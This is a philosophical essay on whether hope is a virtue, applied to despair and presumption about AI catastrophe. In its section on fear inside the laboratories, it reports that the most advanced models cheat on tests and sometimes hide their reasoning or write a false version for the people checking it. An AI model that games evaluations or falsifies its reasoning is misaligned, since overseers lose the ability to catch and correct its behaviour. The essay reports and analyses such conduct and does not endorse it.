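Han-Pile and Stern also address the objection that nobody can cultivate hope. *Hope and Agency* gives reasons to doubt the claim, made by the writer in The Conversation, that people can simply choose to hope. Han-Pile adapts Adrienne Martin's example of two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who are trying a drug that has less than a 1% chance of curing them. Both say they hope for a cure, but Alan mostly talks about how unlikely it is, while the bare possibility keeps Bess going. Han-Pile adds a third patient, Chris, who hears the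 same figure and despairs. She thinks that very low odds act on people as a reason not to hope, and that Chris can't get rid of that reason by deciding to. People can't always stop hoping by an effort of will either. Someone in love, for example, may seize on trifles as signs of encouragement.

Han-Pile and Stern reply that people have a "medio-passive" kind of control over hope, which is neither active nor passive. Falling asleep may be a fair comparison, since people can't do it just by deciding to, but they can go to bed and turn off the light. If hope is like that, Chris could spend time with Bess, or try to turn his thoughts away from sad things, as Aquinas recommended, and hope might or might not follow. This is enough control for hope to be a virtue, since courage is a virtue even though a coward can't become brave just by deciding to.

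### Projects and priorities

Mason (2022) offers another defense of hope in *The Virtue of Hope in a Turbulent World*, arguing that people need it to engage in a broad kind of project that is essential to a meaningful life. Bringing up a child or writing a book would presumably count, since either takes years and may fail. Mason infers that hope is valuable in itself and not only for its results. She calls it a structural virtue, a term philosophers use for traits such as patience and self-control, which concern how well people pursue their ends rather than which ends they have. People who lack hope tend to slip into despair, cynicism or fantasy. Fantasy belongs in that list because a man who daydreams about a novel he never begins has given up on writing it as completely as a cynic would, although van Hooft treats fantasy as too much hope rather than too little.

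Milona suspects that someone who pursues a medical career with no hope of becoming a doctor is really pursuing something else, such as pleasing her parents, and this supports Mason. Pessimists who say they work against AI catastrophe without hope may be an exception. A harder case for Mason is Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people, whose story Woolfrey takes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear. Plenty Coups couldn't imagine what his people would become after they lost their land and the way of life that had made them who they were, yet he had what Lear calls "radical hope". This hope can't have sustained the old projects, which were no longer possible, and at most it left room for new ones that nobody could yet describe.

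If hope sustains projects of any kind, it will sustain wicked ones. Milona mentions people who hope to join the Mafia or to become excellent thieves, and Woolfrey mentions hoping that the neighbours go bankrupt. In *Of Hope, Considered In Itself*, Aquinas raised a similar objection, that hope is not a virtue because people can make bad use of it and nobody can make bad use of a virtue. He answered that no one can misuse a hope that actually reaches God, just as no one can misuse a moral virtue that actually follows reason. A secular philosopher can keep the part about reason and say that the persistent thief lacks the virtue of hope because he hopes for something he has good reason not to want. This reply is sound, but it implies that nobody can hope virtuously without some justice and good sense, and a critic may ask whether the virtue lies entirely in those qualities rather than in the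 hope.

Bobier (2018) argues in *Why Hope is not a Moral Virtue* that the moderns have mistaken a passion for a virtue, and that Aquinas was right to recognize hope only as a passion and as a theological virtue. According to Marvin's summary, Bobier thinks philosophers have moved too quickly from noticing that hope is valuable to calling it a virtue, and that prudence and other virtues can guide the passion well enough.

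Milona agrees that some philosophers have made this mistake. Adam Kadlac argued that serious hopes can be virtues because they encourage courage, solidarity and a realistic view of the world. But Aristotle also saw that hope supports courage, and he still counted it as a feeling, not a virtue. Milona therefore looks for a trait that regulates hope. Bobier also objects that hope lacks its own area of life, which every moral virtue has, as courage has danger and temperance has food, drink and sex. People hope for things as different as a successful grant proposal, a friend remembering their birthday and world peace. Philosophers could posit a separate virtue for each area, such as parental hope or political hope, but Milona thinks this would produce too many virtues.

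Milona's own answer is that the virtue of hope is close to what people call having your priorities straight. He imagines Vincent, a literature professor who is also a father, a friend, a citizen and an amateur painter. Vincent is at the office one evening, finishing a paper for publication, and his son has a lead role in a school play that opens that night. He hasn't promised to go, and his son would understand if he didn't. If his priorities are straight, he goes because he wants to support his son, not to avoid an argument with his wife. Milona thinks choices about how to spend one's time are the area of life that Bobier couldn't find for hope. Courage doesn't cover them, since Vincent isn't afraid of anything, and neither does temperance, since he may expect to enjoy both evenings equally.

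Milona holds that giving something priority means having strong hopes about it and acting on them. The strength of a hope depends on how much it influences what a person attends to, feels, is moved to do and sees reason to do. Someone with the virtue has the right central hopes in the right order. People can go wrong by hoping for the wrong things, or by hoping for good things too strongly or too weakly relative to one another. A father, for example, may sincerely hope to be close to his son but still think about work whenever they are together.

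Bobier also objects that hoping well takes two separate dispositions. A person has to judge correctly what is possible, which is an intellectual matter, and want the right things to the right degree. Milona replies that hope doesn't require a belief about the odds. A man who has often been lucky with the number eight may feel that he will probably win with a scratch card called Lucky 8s, even though he believes he almost certainly won't. The virtue of hope trains such feelings to agree with reason, as courage does for someone who is afraid to step onto the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a viewing platform she knows is safe.

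This covers people whose feelings don't match their sound beliefs, but not people whose beliefs about the odds are wrong. Bobier is right that they need good judgement as well. But brave people need it too, because someone who badly misjudges a danger can't respond to it well, and Bobier still counts courage as a virtue. So needing good judgement shouldn't disqualify hope as a virtue either.

Milona has probably found a real virtue, but it's less clear that it is the one between despair and presumption. Vincent could have all his hopes in the right order and still give up on one too early, or expect his wife to do everything that his hopes for their son require. Milona might answer that a hope abandoned too early wasn't as strong as it should have been. But a hope's strength is how much it influences a person, and two people can care equally about a thing while only one of them treats it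 as lost. Milona concedes that followers of Aquinas may not recognize their virtue in his account. He thinks Augustine is a better match, because for Augustine virtue was "rightly ordered love" and hope was a form of love.

### Hope in the search for truth

Before she edited the collection, Snow proposed in 2013 that hope can be an intellectual virtue, meaning a trait that helps people gain knowledge. *Hope as an Intellectual Virtue?* (Cobb, 2015) summarizes her argument that hope motivates people to pursue important truths, gives them dispositions that help them succeed, and provides a method for carrying on with long intellectual projects. Woolfrey describes Snow's example of a researcher who keeps working because she is confident she can find the truth she seeks. Like Snow, Woolfrey treats hopefulness as the trait and individual hopes as its products. In Woolfrey's version, people with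 too much hopefulness naively assume that everything will work out or is "meant to be", which makes them complacent and likely to be disappointed, while people with too little are paralysed or despair.

Aaron Cobb objects that hope can work as an intellectual virtue only after other cognitive excellences have corrected it. Hope may keep a mathematician working for ten years to prove something false, but she will find the mistake only if she is willing to look for counterexamples. *Why Hope Cannot Be an Intellectual Virtue* (2021) makes the stronger claim in its title, arguing that no one can assess whether a hope is reasonable without also assessing the belief that what is hoped for is possible. It adds that philosophers have set the standard for reasonable hope too low to satisfy anyone who takes responsibility for her beliefs.

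Cobb's point seems right, and Snow could accept most of it. The mathematician does need other virtues to know when to stop, but without hope she would never have started, and neither would the people who spend ten years proving something true. Still, we should be cautious about treating hope as a guide to the truth, because it can give people a reason to keep looking at the evidence but not a way to judge what it shows.

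William James defended hope against people who worry only about being fooled by it. He asked what proof there is that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear". He was defending religious belief where the evidence can't decide the question and believing makes people better off. His argument doesn't justify believing the happier answer in other cases, but it does show that someone who always assumes the worst is still choosing to risk being fooled by fear.

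### Whether hope is good for the person who hopes

Nearly all the contributors to Snow's collection think that hope is a virtue, and Young complains that the opposing case gets little attention. Liz Gulliford, writing from the perspective of positive psychology, reports that people who see the obstacles to their hopes as internal and permanent suffer from depression. When psychologists teach them to see the obstacles as external and temporary, they become more hopeful and their mental health improves a great deal. She concludes that hope is a virtue because it is good for people. Young's remark that Machiavelli's prince also benefits from cunning and ruthlessness counts most strongly against her argument.

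That doesn't follow, as Young says. Another problem is that some obstacles really are internal and permanent, so patients who feel better because they have learned to see every obstacle as temporary may have acquired unwarranted optimism rather than a virtue. Marvin raises a related problem with medical examples in general. In interviews with dying patients that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross published in 1969, a Mrs C says she has always held on to hope, though she has no particular treatment or plan in mind. Marvin thinks "optimism" would describe her attitude better. If patients often use "hope" this way, evidence that hope is good for them may be evidence about optimism instead.

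Han-Pile and Stern are in a better position than Gulliford. They argue that hope is good for the person who has it, but they do so to answer critics who deny this, and they don't treat it as enough to make hope a virtue. They also argue that hope lies between two vices and that people can cultivate it. They still need to exclude the prince, who might cultivate a ruthlessness that is neither too hasty nor too timid. The requirement that excludes the thief also excludes the prince, because he uses his skills for ends he has good reason not to pursue.

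The oldest objection to hope is that it does people no good. According to Adam Potkay's essay in the collection, the Greeks and Romans thought hope was impious, because the gods decide what happens, and corrupting, because people generally hope for forbidden things. They also thought it made people act on emotion and exposed them to anxiety and disappointment. The complaint about anxiety has lasted best. Seneca compared fear and hope to "a prisoner and the escort he is handcuffed to" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought both belong to a mind in suspense about the future, and he advised people to live in the present. In the seventeenth century, Spinoza agreed that hope never comes without fear and inferred that hope can't be good in itself. In the twentieth century, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that whoever lives in the present lives without fear or hope.

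Young takes this seriously, because he thinks peace of mind is valuable and that people who live on the internet rarely get any. His solution is to have both hope and peace of mind. He suggests that people could act on their hopes the way a good actor throws herself into a part, knowing that nothing on the stage can hurt her. He draws on the Buddhist idea that the self that hopes, and the world it hopes about, are illusions. His solution may well work for someone who believes this, but it offers little to a mother who thinks that her children are real and could die.

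A better reply is that giving up hope wouldn't bring peace of mind by itself. Hope and fear go together because both come from caring about something uncertain. A mother waiting outside an operating theatre can't get rid of her fear by ceasing to hope. She would have to become certain of the outcome or care less about her child, and most people would think worse of her for caring less. Moderate fear is also useful, as Aquinas saw, so getting rid of it would also do some harm. The New Statesman essay concedes that hope may hurt more than despair, but argues that people who hold on to a possibility keep some sense that they might still act.

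The Stoics are right, though, that people can live with more suspense than is good for them. Once the mother has asked the surgeon everything she needs to know, she gains nothing by going over the odds again. The twentieth-century French philosopher Gabriel Marcel described a sick man who hopes to be well by a certain date and may despair if he is still sick when it comes. Marcel thought such a man would do better to see that everything is not necessarily lost even if there is no cure. For Marcel, this ultimately depended on faith in God. An unbeliever might come to a similar view if he has friends or work that he would still care about without the cure.

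## Despair about AI

Critics of people who worry about AI often call them doomers. The word conflates holding certain beliefs about AI, feeling a certain way and having given up, though any one of these can be true of a person without the others.

A high P(doom) is a belief about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and people who hold it can still work to prevent one. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and his job is to reduce that chance. In 2021, five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who were also working on the problem, put the chance of AI going badly wrong at between 66% and 98%.

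Grief and fear are feelings. The title *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) comes from a political scientist's answer when Torres asked him, around 2017, how he was doing. The answer describes how his days felt, and he may well have kept working. Torres calls a public mood "existential" when it depends on what people assume about extinction, including whether it is possible, how probable it is and whether it is inevitable in the long run. People in a dark mood easily move from one of these assumptions to the next. But someone can believe that humanity will eventually die out, as most species do, without drawing any conclusion about this decade.

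Despair means giving up, and it doesn't require a high P(doom). A man who puts the risk at 5%, decides that the companies will do as they like, and stops paying attention is closer to despair than Hubinger is. He doesn't have to be sad, either, and may find giving up a relief. A fair test of whether he has despaired is how he responds when someone offers him something useful to do.

### From "likely" to "pointless"

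Despair can look like the conclusion of an argument. Suppose an engineer, Maya, puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 80%. She concludes that it will happen, that it will happen whatever anyone does, that she can't affect it, and so that nothing she does matters.

Maya first rounds 80% up to 100%, which ignores a one-in-five chance that things go well. She then moves from "it will happen" to "it will happen whatever anyone does", which would be wrong even if she were certain. A cook can be certain that a pan will burn if he leaves it on the stove, and take it off for that reason. Her second step assumes fatalism, and nothing in her forecast supports it.

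Ancient philosophers called this step the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero reports it in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He replied that some events are fated together. If Laius is fated to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. Likewise, if a patient is fated to recover through a doctor's care, calling the doctor is part of how the recovery happens.

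The reply works just as well when no one invokes fate, because a forecast already includes a guess about what people will do. Maya might think that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if governments and companies slow down and 90% if they don't, and that there is a 25% chance they will. Her overall estimate is then 80%, which doesn't show the difference of 40 percentage points that depends entirely on human choices. Paul Christiano likewise estimates a higher risk if AI companies take no precautions.

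Fatalism is sometimes true. If an asteroid too large to deflect were a week away, nothing people did would change its path. To show that AI is like this, a fatalist would need evidence that the risk stays about the same under every policy anyone could adopt. Fatalists usually cite competition, since if one company stops, its rivals carry on. That is a good reason to doubt that one company can prevent a catastrophe by stopping, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk would remain if they all stopped.

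Maya could make a better argument, that humanity can change the outcome but she can't. Her effect is certainly small, but small effects on large risks can be worth having. If her work lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in ten million, it would save 800 lives on average in a world of eight billion people. If her work were just as likely to make things worse, it would save none on average. She may also find, after looking honestly, that she has no skill anyone needs. Aquinas excused the physician who gives up on a patient he cannot heal, and Maya could leave alignment research to others on similar grounds without despairing. But this would excuse her only from that kind of work. It wouldn't show that the outcome is settled, and her children would still need her.

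### Death with dignity

The best-known statement of hopelessness about AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, which announced that MIRI, the institute he founded, had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. The title was a joke, and a closing exchange jokingly suggested that the whole post might be one, but he meant the rest. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, and that survival was unattainable. He expected managers to find reasons to continue even if a researcher found signs that an AI system was planning to kill people. If the more careful companies did hold back, he expected a less careful one to destroy the world about a year later.

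People who believe humanity has almost no chance of surviving AI have trouble staying motivated, because doubling a chance of nearly zero leaves it at nearly zero. Yudkowsky proposed that they redefine success as helping humanity die with a little more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log-odds of survival.

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 1% chance gives odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is a bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit:

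log-odds = log₂(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of survival.

| Change in the chance of survival | Change in the odds | Bits gained | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 1:9,999 to 1:4,999 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1% to 2% | 1:99 to 1:49 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 50% to 51% | 1:1 to 51:49 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 1.00 | 16.7 |

On this scale, going from 0.01% to 0.02% counts for as much as going from 1% to 2%. That helps morale, because a researcher who thinks the situation is terrible can still see herself making progress. It also corrects the error of treating a very small chance as zero.

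Measuring progress in bits of log-odds is a reasonable way to keep going, but using it to choose between projects is risky. Log-odds and probability rank projects the same way when both are based on the overall chance of survival, because whatever raises one raises the other. The rankings can differ if someone averages the gains in bits across scenarios. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that alignment is very hard, with a 0.01% chance of survival, and that it is manageable, with a 50% chance. One project would double the chance in the hard case, and another would raise it from 50% to 60% in the manageable case. The first gains about half a bit on average and the second less than a third of a bit. Yet the second adds five percentage points to the overall chance of survival, a thousand times as much as the first.

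Yudkowsky did not always reason in bits. He wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard. That makes sense if the aim is to raise the probability of survival, since a gain of one bit raises it most when it is near 50%. Measured as dignity, however, a bit gained late would be worth as much as a bit gained early.

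Much of the post warns against things desperate people do. Yudkowsky told readers not to lie to keep others calm, and not to break their ethical rules for a scheme that wouldn't work anyway. His harshest criticism was for people who defend an unlikely plan by saying that everyone dies anyway if it fails, so they may as well assume it will work. He thought a person could reasonably do this once at most, and that in practice people do it again whenever they meet an unpleasant fact. The arithmetic supports him, since someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, is planning for a world with only a one in a thousand chance of being real.

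Readers reacted very differently. One said that helping humanity die with dignity was emotionally equivalent to giving up. Another wrote that the post brought him to tears. A third said it had convinced him to try to solve alignment, because he now saw that he couldn't leave it to the experts.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, accepted Yudkowsky's aim but objected to his slogan. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he points out that people mostly use "dying with dignity" about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He found the phrase depressing and took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage. She does better to work out which cards could still win her the game, called her outs, and play as if she will draw one, even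 though she knows she will probably lose.

Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better attitude, and he says hope is compatible with long odds. He doesn't claim the phrase will suit everyone. His evidence that Yudkowsky's tone does harm is one conversation with a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail.

Several commenters objected that a Magic player knows what is in her deck, whereas nobody knows humanity's outs. An apparent out may not be one, and people may be able to think of only a small share of those that exist. Someone who plays to the outs he has thought of may ruin others he never noticed. For example, a person convinced that buying time is the only way to survive might try something drastic to slow a company down, and so discredit everyone who was persuading it to be careful. One commenter added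 that plans that do great damage are much easier to find than plans that solve the problem. Another imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership and working at cross-purposes.

Ladish replied that he didn't know of any outs but was working on things they might require. He thought the shortage of people trying to come up with plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. The commenters have the better case on method, because the analogy encourages people to bet everything on one card, which only makes sense if they know the deck. But uncertainty about outs is a problem for Yudkowsky's measure too, because nobody can say how many bits a project is worth without some idea of how it could help. One defender of the measure suggested that people are better at sensing which of two plans is more dignified than which is likelier to prevent extinction. That may be true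 in obvious cases, such as whether to ignore a warning, but it's harder to believe when the choice is between two research programmes.

### Whether Yudkowsky despaired

Taken literally, the post is a declaration of despair. Yudkowsky calls survival unattainable and tells readers not to set their hearts on it and to shift their efforts to something else.

But the substitute goal is itself measured in chances of survival, so a person who follows his advice keeps working on the goal he has supposedly abandoned. The zero in the post is also rounded. In one passage he allows for schemes with a chance of about 0.1%, and he thinks his picture of the situation could turn out to be wrong in some helpful way, in which case those who had kept working honestly would be best placed to use the opening. He is very pessimistic, but he doesn't despair, because he wants the outcome, thinks it barely possible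 and prepares for the chance, which is most of what hope requires. Hope also requires a willingness to dwell on the outcome, and he deliberately avoids doing so because he thinks it would corrupt his judgement.

"Death with Dignity" could still lead other people to despair. A reader who notices the word "unattainable" but skips the discussion of log-odds has a reason to stop trying, and a slogan taken from end-of-life care does nothing to change that impression.

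Yudkowsky's actions since then support the milder reading. MIRI (2025) says it focused mainly on technical research into building very capable AI without catastrophe until about 2022, and has since worked to raise the alarm about the race to build it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, said they were less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that a worldwide delay could succeed. Yudkowsky also helped Bensinger and colleagues write *The Problem*, which is just as grim about the present course but still calls for policies to change it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) celebrated "still being alive and fighting" and called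 for "all hands on deck".

He may have become more hopeful about politics, or he may have kept doing whatever seemed to have the best chance. In 2022 he had written that persuading the careful companies would gain about a year. A campaign to stop everyone would not have that limit if it succeeded.

### Acting without hope

Some people who work on AI risk say they don't need hope. In *Fighting without hope*, Akash, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates epistemic hope (thinking a plan is likely to work), emotional hope (feeling good about it) and effort (the time and energy a person gives it). Akash describes three people who all work hard. Alice thinks her plan is 80% likely to work and feels good about it. Bob gives his plan less than a 10% chance, but he is proud of his colleagues for attempting something so difficult. Carol gives her plan the same odds and feels frustrated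 and hopeless.

Akash concludes that people can give up hope and keep working on AI risk. His distinctions are useful, but "epistemic hope" is really optimism, and Bob plainly hopes without it. Whether Carol hopes depends on why she works. Akash suggests that she may have something to protect, or may think trying makes sense because the forecast might be wrong. In either case she is treating success as possible, however she feels. He also suggests that she may work from habit or to impress her friends. In that case she is acting without hope, and we would expect her to drift towards whatever her friends find impressive.

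One reader of the post finds something close to hope in doubting his own forecast. His model of the world gives less than a 1% chance of success, but he isn't confident in the model. This doubt would usually raise his overall estimate as well as widen its range, though he says it only widens the range. If he is 90% sure of a model that gives 1%, and would otherwise guess 30%, his overall estimate is 3.9%. People who announce a tiny probability have often left out the chance that their model is wrong.

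Another reader defends the older, tragic kind of heroism, in which people fight an enemy they know will beat them. He argues that pessimists can talk themselves into despair, and that a firm commitment keeps people going until new information arrives. This is a sound reason not to quit after a bad week. It is also a reason for hope, as he half admits, because new information is only worth waiting for if it could be good. But the same commitment can keep someone loyal to a plan for years after the evidence has stopped supporting it.

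An essay on being at peace with doom claims that a person can work hard against catastrophe while believing that the work makes no difference. The writer, who credits meditation for this attitude, compares it to enjoying video games that the player always loses. He admits that games show players their progress, which work on AI risk may not. He then describes a strategy game in which he had lost nearly everything and could build only bags of dirt. He refused to concede, his opponent grew careless, and he won. The story counts against his thesis, since he was wrong to think that his efforts were futile. His peace of mind seems real and useful, and it resembles what the Stoics wanted. But if he were sure that nothing he did made a difference, his calm would give him no reason to choose this work over any other activity.

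The philosopher Mara van der Lugt offers a more careful version in her book *Hopeful Pessimism*. The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* quotes her on Albert Camus, the French novelist who joined the resistance to the Nazis. In her reading, Camus holds that people should act without any confidence in victory, because they owe it to others to prevent their suffering as best they can. She wants people to work for change while expecting nothing from their efforts except the knowledge that they did what they should.

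Duty is a steadier motive than a forecast because it doesn't change with each month's news, but it can't entirely replace hope. People with a duty to others to prevent suffering as best they can must think they might prevent some. Van der Lugt seems to agree, because she also writes that the future is uncertain and that change for the better is therefore always possible. She does reject the expectation of success. The newspaper's main examples of hope going wrong, the beliefs that technology will fix the climate and that Vladimir Putin will become a peacemaker, are cases of unwarranted optimism. Van der Lugt's own position is a way of hoping, despite the headline's advice to forget hope.

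Most people who say they act without hope have moved their hope to something smaller. Akash keeps up his spirits by remembering Irena Sendler, who helped smuggle Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto. She had no means of ending the Holocaust, but she could get a particular child past a particular guard, and nobody would call her hopeless.

### Fear inside the laboratories

In November 2026 the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said that many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release the strongest internal models, which have been difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Training that rewards models for passing tests also makes them better at cheating. Researchers used to catch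 bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false version for the people checking it.

Most of this is well-founded fear. Some of the insiders think the problem is fixable, so they are pessimistic about the present but hopeful about the future. Others think the companies should stop training new models. Calling for a halt is a way of pursuing the good outcome, even if it can sound like despair. One researcher told Mills that once models are smarter than people, many existing safety schemes "sort of go out the window". That researcher has lost confidence in those schemes but could still look for others.

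Other evidence suggests that frightened employees are still trying to change things. Tang reports that more than 1,000 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to support international cooperation on the speed of AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September and used his resignation to warn the public rather than simply to withdraw. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes a departing employee who said the companies are "gambling with our lives".

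Despair inside a laboratory would probably be quieter. An engineer might believe that the next model will be dangerous and keep training it because somebody else would do it anyway. She would be making the same mistake as Maya. Mills's report can't show how many employees think this way, because it doesn't give the share of staff who do, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried, and more willing to act, than their colleagues. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. If staff came to believe that speaking up changes nothing, their fear could turn into despair fairly quickly.

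OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it may hold back even when that is costly. These answers matter because an employee who sees their company delay a model after a warning has evidence against the idle argument.

### Giving up on a plan

None of this means people should persist with whatever they are doing. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a man who decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. As the years pass he grows more doubtful, but he can't give up because so much is at stake. The commenter thought the man should aim at something like a flying car instead. High stakes are a reason to look hard for a plan that works, but they don't make a bad plan more likely to work.

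Low odds of success aren't enough reason to abandon a plan. People should compare the plan with what else they could do with the time, but they often ask whether it will probably fail instead. A plan with a 2% chance of success is worth keeping if the best alternative has a 1% chance, and a plan with a 40% chance is worth dropping if the same effort would have a 60% chance elsewhere.

When MIRI turned away from technical research, it dropped a plan but kept its goal. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update summarized the reasoning: if researchers can't speed up alignment, people have to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He also saw a drawback, since staff hired for their technical skill and optimism about alignment would now have to do policy and public outreach.

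A bleak forecast can help people decide what to work on. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that without a slowdown, superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028. He thinks that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, only a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months would avoid catastrophe. He says most people in AI safety who don't do technical work are following plans too slow to produce results by then. He wants them to press the companies to slow down voluntarily, lobby California's government, or lobby Washington if an incident about ten times worse than the summer's hacking of the AI company Hugging Face changes the politics. He also wants some researchers to keep working on alignment in case the slowdown never comes.

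Jurkovic gives up on the slow plans in the right way, by explaining why they fail and what should replace them. The weakness of his advice is that it depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. If it takes ten years, a programme that trains young researchers now would be very valuable, and a movement that had shut down all such programmes would regret it. His advice is better for someone who can switch quickly than for someone halfway through building an institution.

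In *Against Desperation*, Seru (2026) has given up on the plan Jurkovic recommends. She doesn't think any meaningful pause will happen, and she expects AI to surpass top human experts, probably within three years, without being aligned in the way its developers want. Many people she hears from say the game is over at that point. She disagrees because she thinks humans might live and flourish alongside AI systems that turn out to want good things.

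Seru has changed her goal as well as her plan, from a future in which humans control AI to one in which they depend on its goodwill. That could be sensible, as it is for Froula's starving man to leave the apple at the top of the tree and eat one he can reach. But he can see that the lower apple is there, while Seru can't be sure that AI will have goodwill. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI systems are very likely to end up with the wrong goals and that building superintelligent ones with such goals would be lethal. If they are right, there may be no goodwill to depend on. Seru calls it a stroke of grace if the new minds want what is good, which suggests that she isn't counting on it.

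Jurkovic and Seru can't both be right about a pause, but each can say what remains worth doing. Giving up on survival itself would take much more. A person would have to know that no plan could work, including plans nobody has thought of yet, and people can't know this if they don't know what their options are.

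## Presumption about AI

If nobody can know that every plan for surviving advanced AI will fail, then success can't be known in advance either. Presumption is counting on success anyway, without doing what it requires or making sure that someone else does. A person with a low P(doom) is not necessarily presumptuous, since the estimate may be well founded.

Suppose two government ministers, Ruth and Daniel, both put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, roughly in line with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Ruth accepts Skorburg's argument that AI agents are still too unreliable to take over. Skorburg also expects them to become reliable eventually, so she pays a team to test them every few months and would raise her estimate if they improved quickly. Daniel treats the same 2% as a reason to close the team down. But the forecasters may have given a low estimate partly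 because they expected governments to keep testing. If so, closing the team would remove one of the reasons for the low estimate Daniel is relying on.

Some estimates of AI risk explicitly depend on how much effort people make. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. The 7% figure should be quoted with those conditions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Greenblatt as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

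People can fall into presumption even when they estimate the risk as high. An executive might put the risk at 20% and go ahead because he trusts his engineers to solve the problems in time.

### Overrating one's own power

Aquinas described two kinds of presumption: overrating one's own power and expecting help without meeting its conditions. The people who argue about AI don't use these categories, so applying them to AI is this report's own extension of his view.

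The closest parallel to the first kind is a company that tries to build a system it doesn't know how to control and counts on controlling it. Developers can still read and understand what their models produce, and they depend on this to find and correct faults. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that many current methods won't work the same way once models act in ways people can't follow. Correcting such a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), his colleague Evan Hubinger says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

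Researchers routinely work on problems they can't yet solve, and doing so isn't presumptuous. The company would be presumptuous if it fixed a launch date and assumed that its engineers were bound to find the missing methods by then. We could ask its managers what test result would make them postpone the launch. If no result would, they are counting on a power they don't have.

Some managers would answer that they aren't confident they can control the system and are building it only because their rivals would be less careful. That isn't overreaching, because they don't claim to be able to control it, but they do claim that the world is safer with them in the race. They need evidence for that claim, including evidence that they are more careful than their rivals.

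### The techno-optimists' case

The best-known defence of optimism about technology is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. He cites the Green Revolution as a response to starvation and vaccines as a response to pandemics. He thinks that markets force sellers to learn from their mistakes or go out of business, and that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that people have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and "we are all responsible for what it holds". Deutsch infers that people have to fight for a better world, which is the opposite of presumption.

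Optimists can point to many failed predictions of disaster. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone started. Nothing on that scale happened. Such failures are evidence that experts can overrate a danger and underrate people's ability to respond, so new predictions of doom deserve some suspicion. But plant breeders had to work for years to produce the new varieties of wheat and rice that helped prevent famine. Their success is a reason to expect solutions when people work on a problem, but not otherwise. The record is also biased, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. And experts' recent forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated how fast it would progress.

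The argument that delay costs lives has a much more careful defender in Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did a great deal to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If AI-developed medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people more expected years of life than never launching if

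(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

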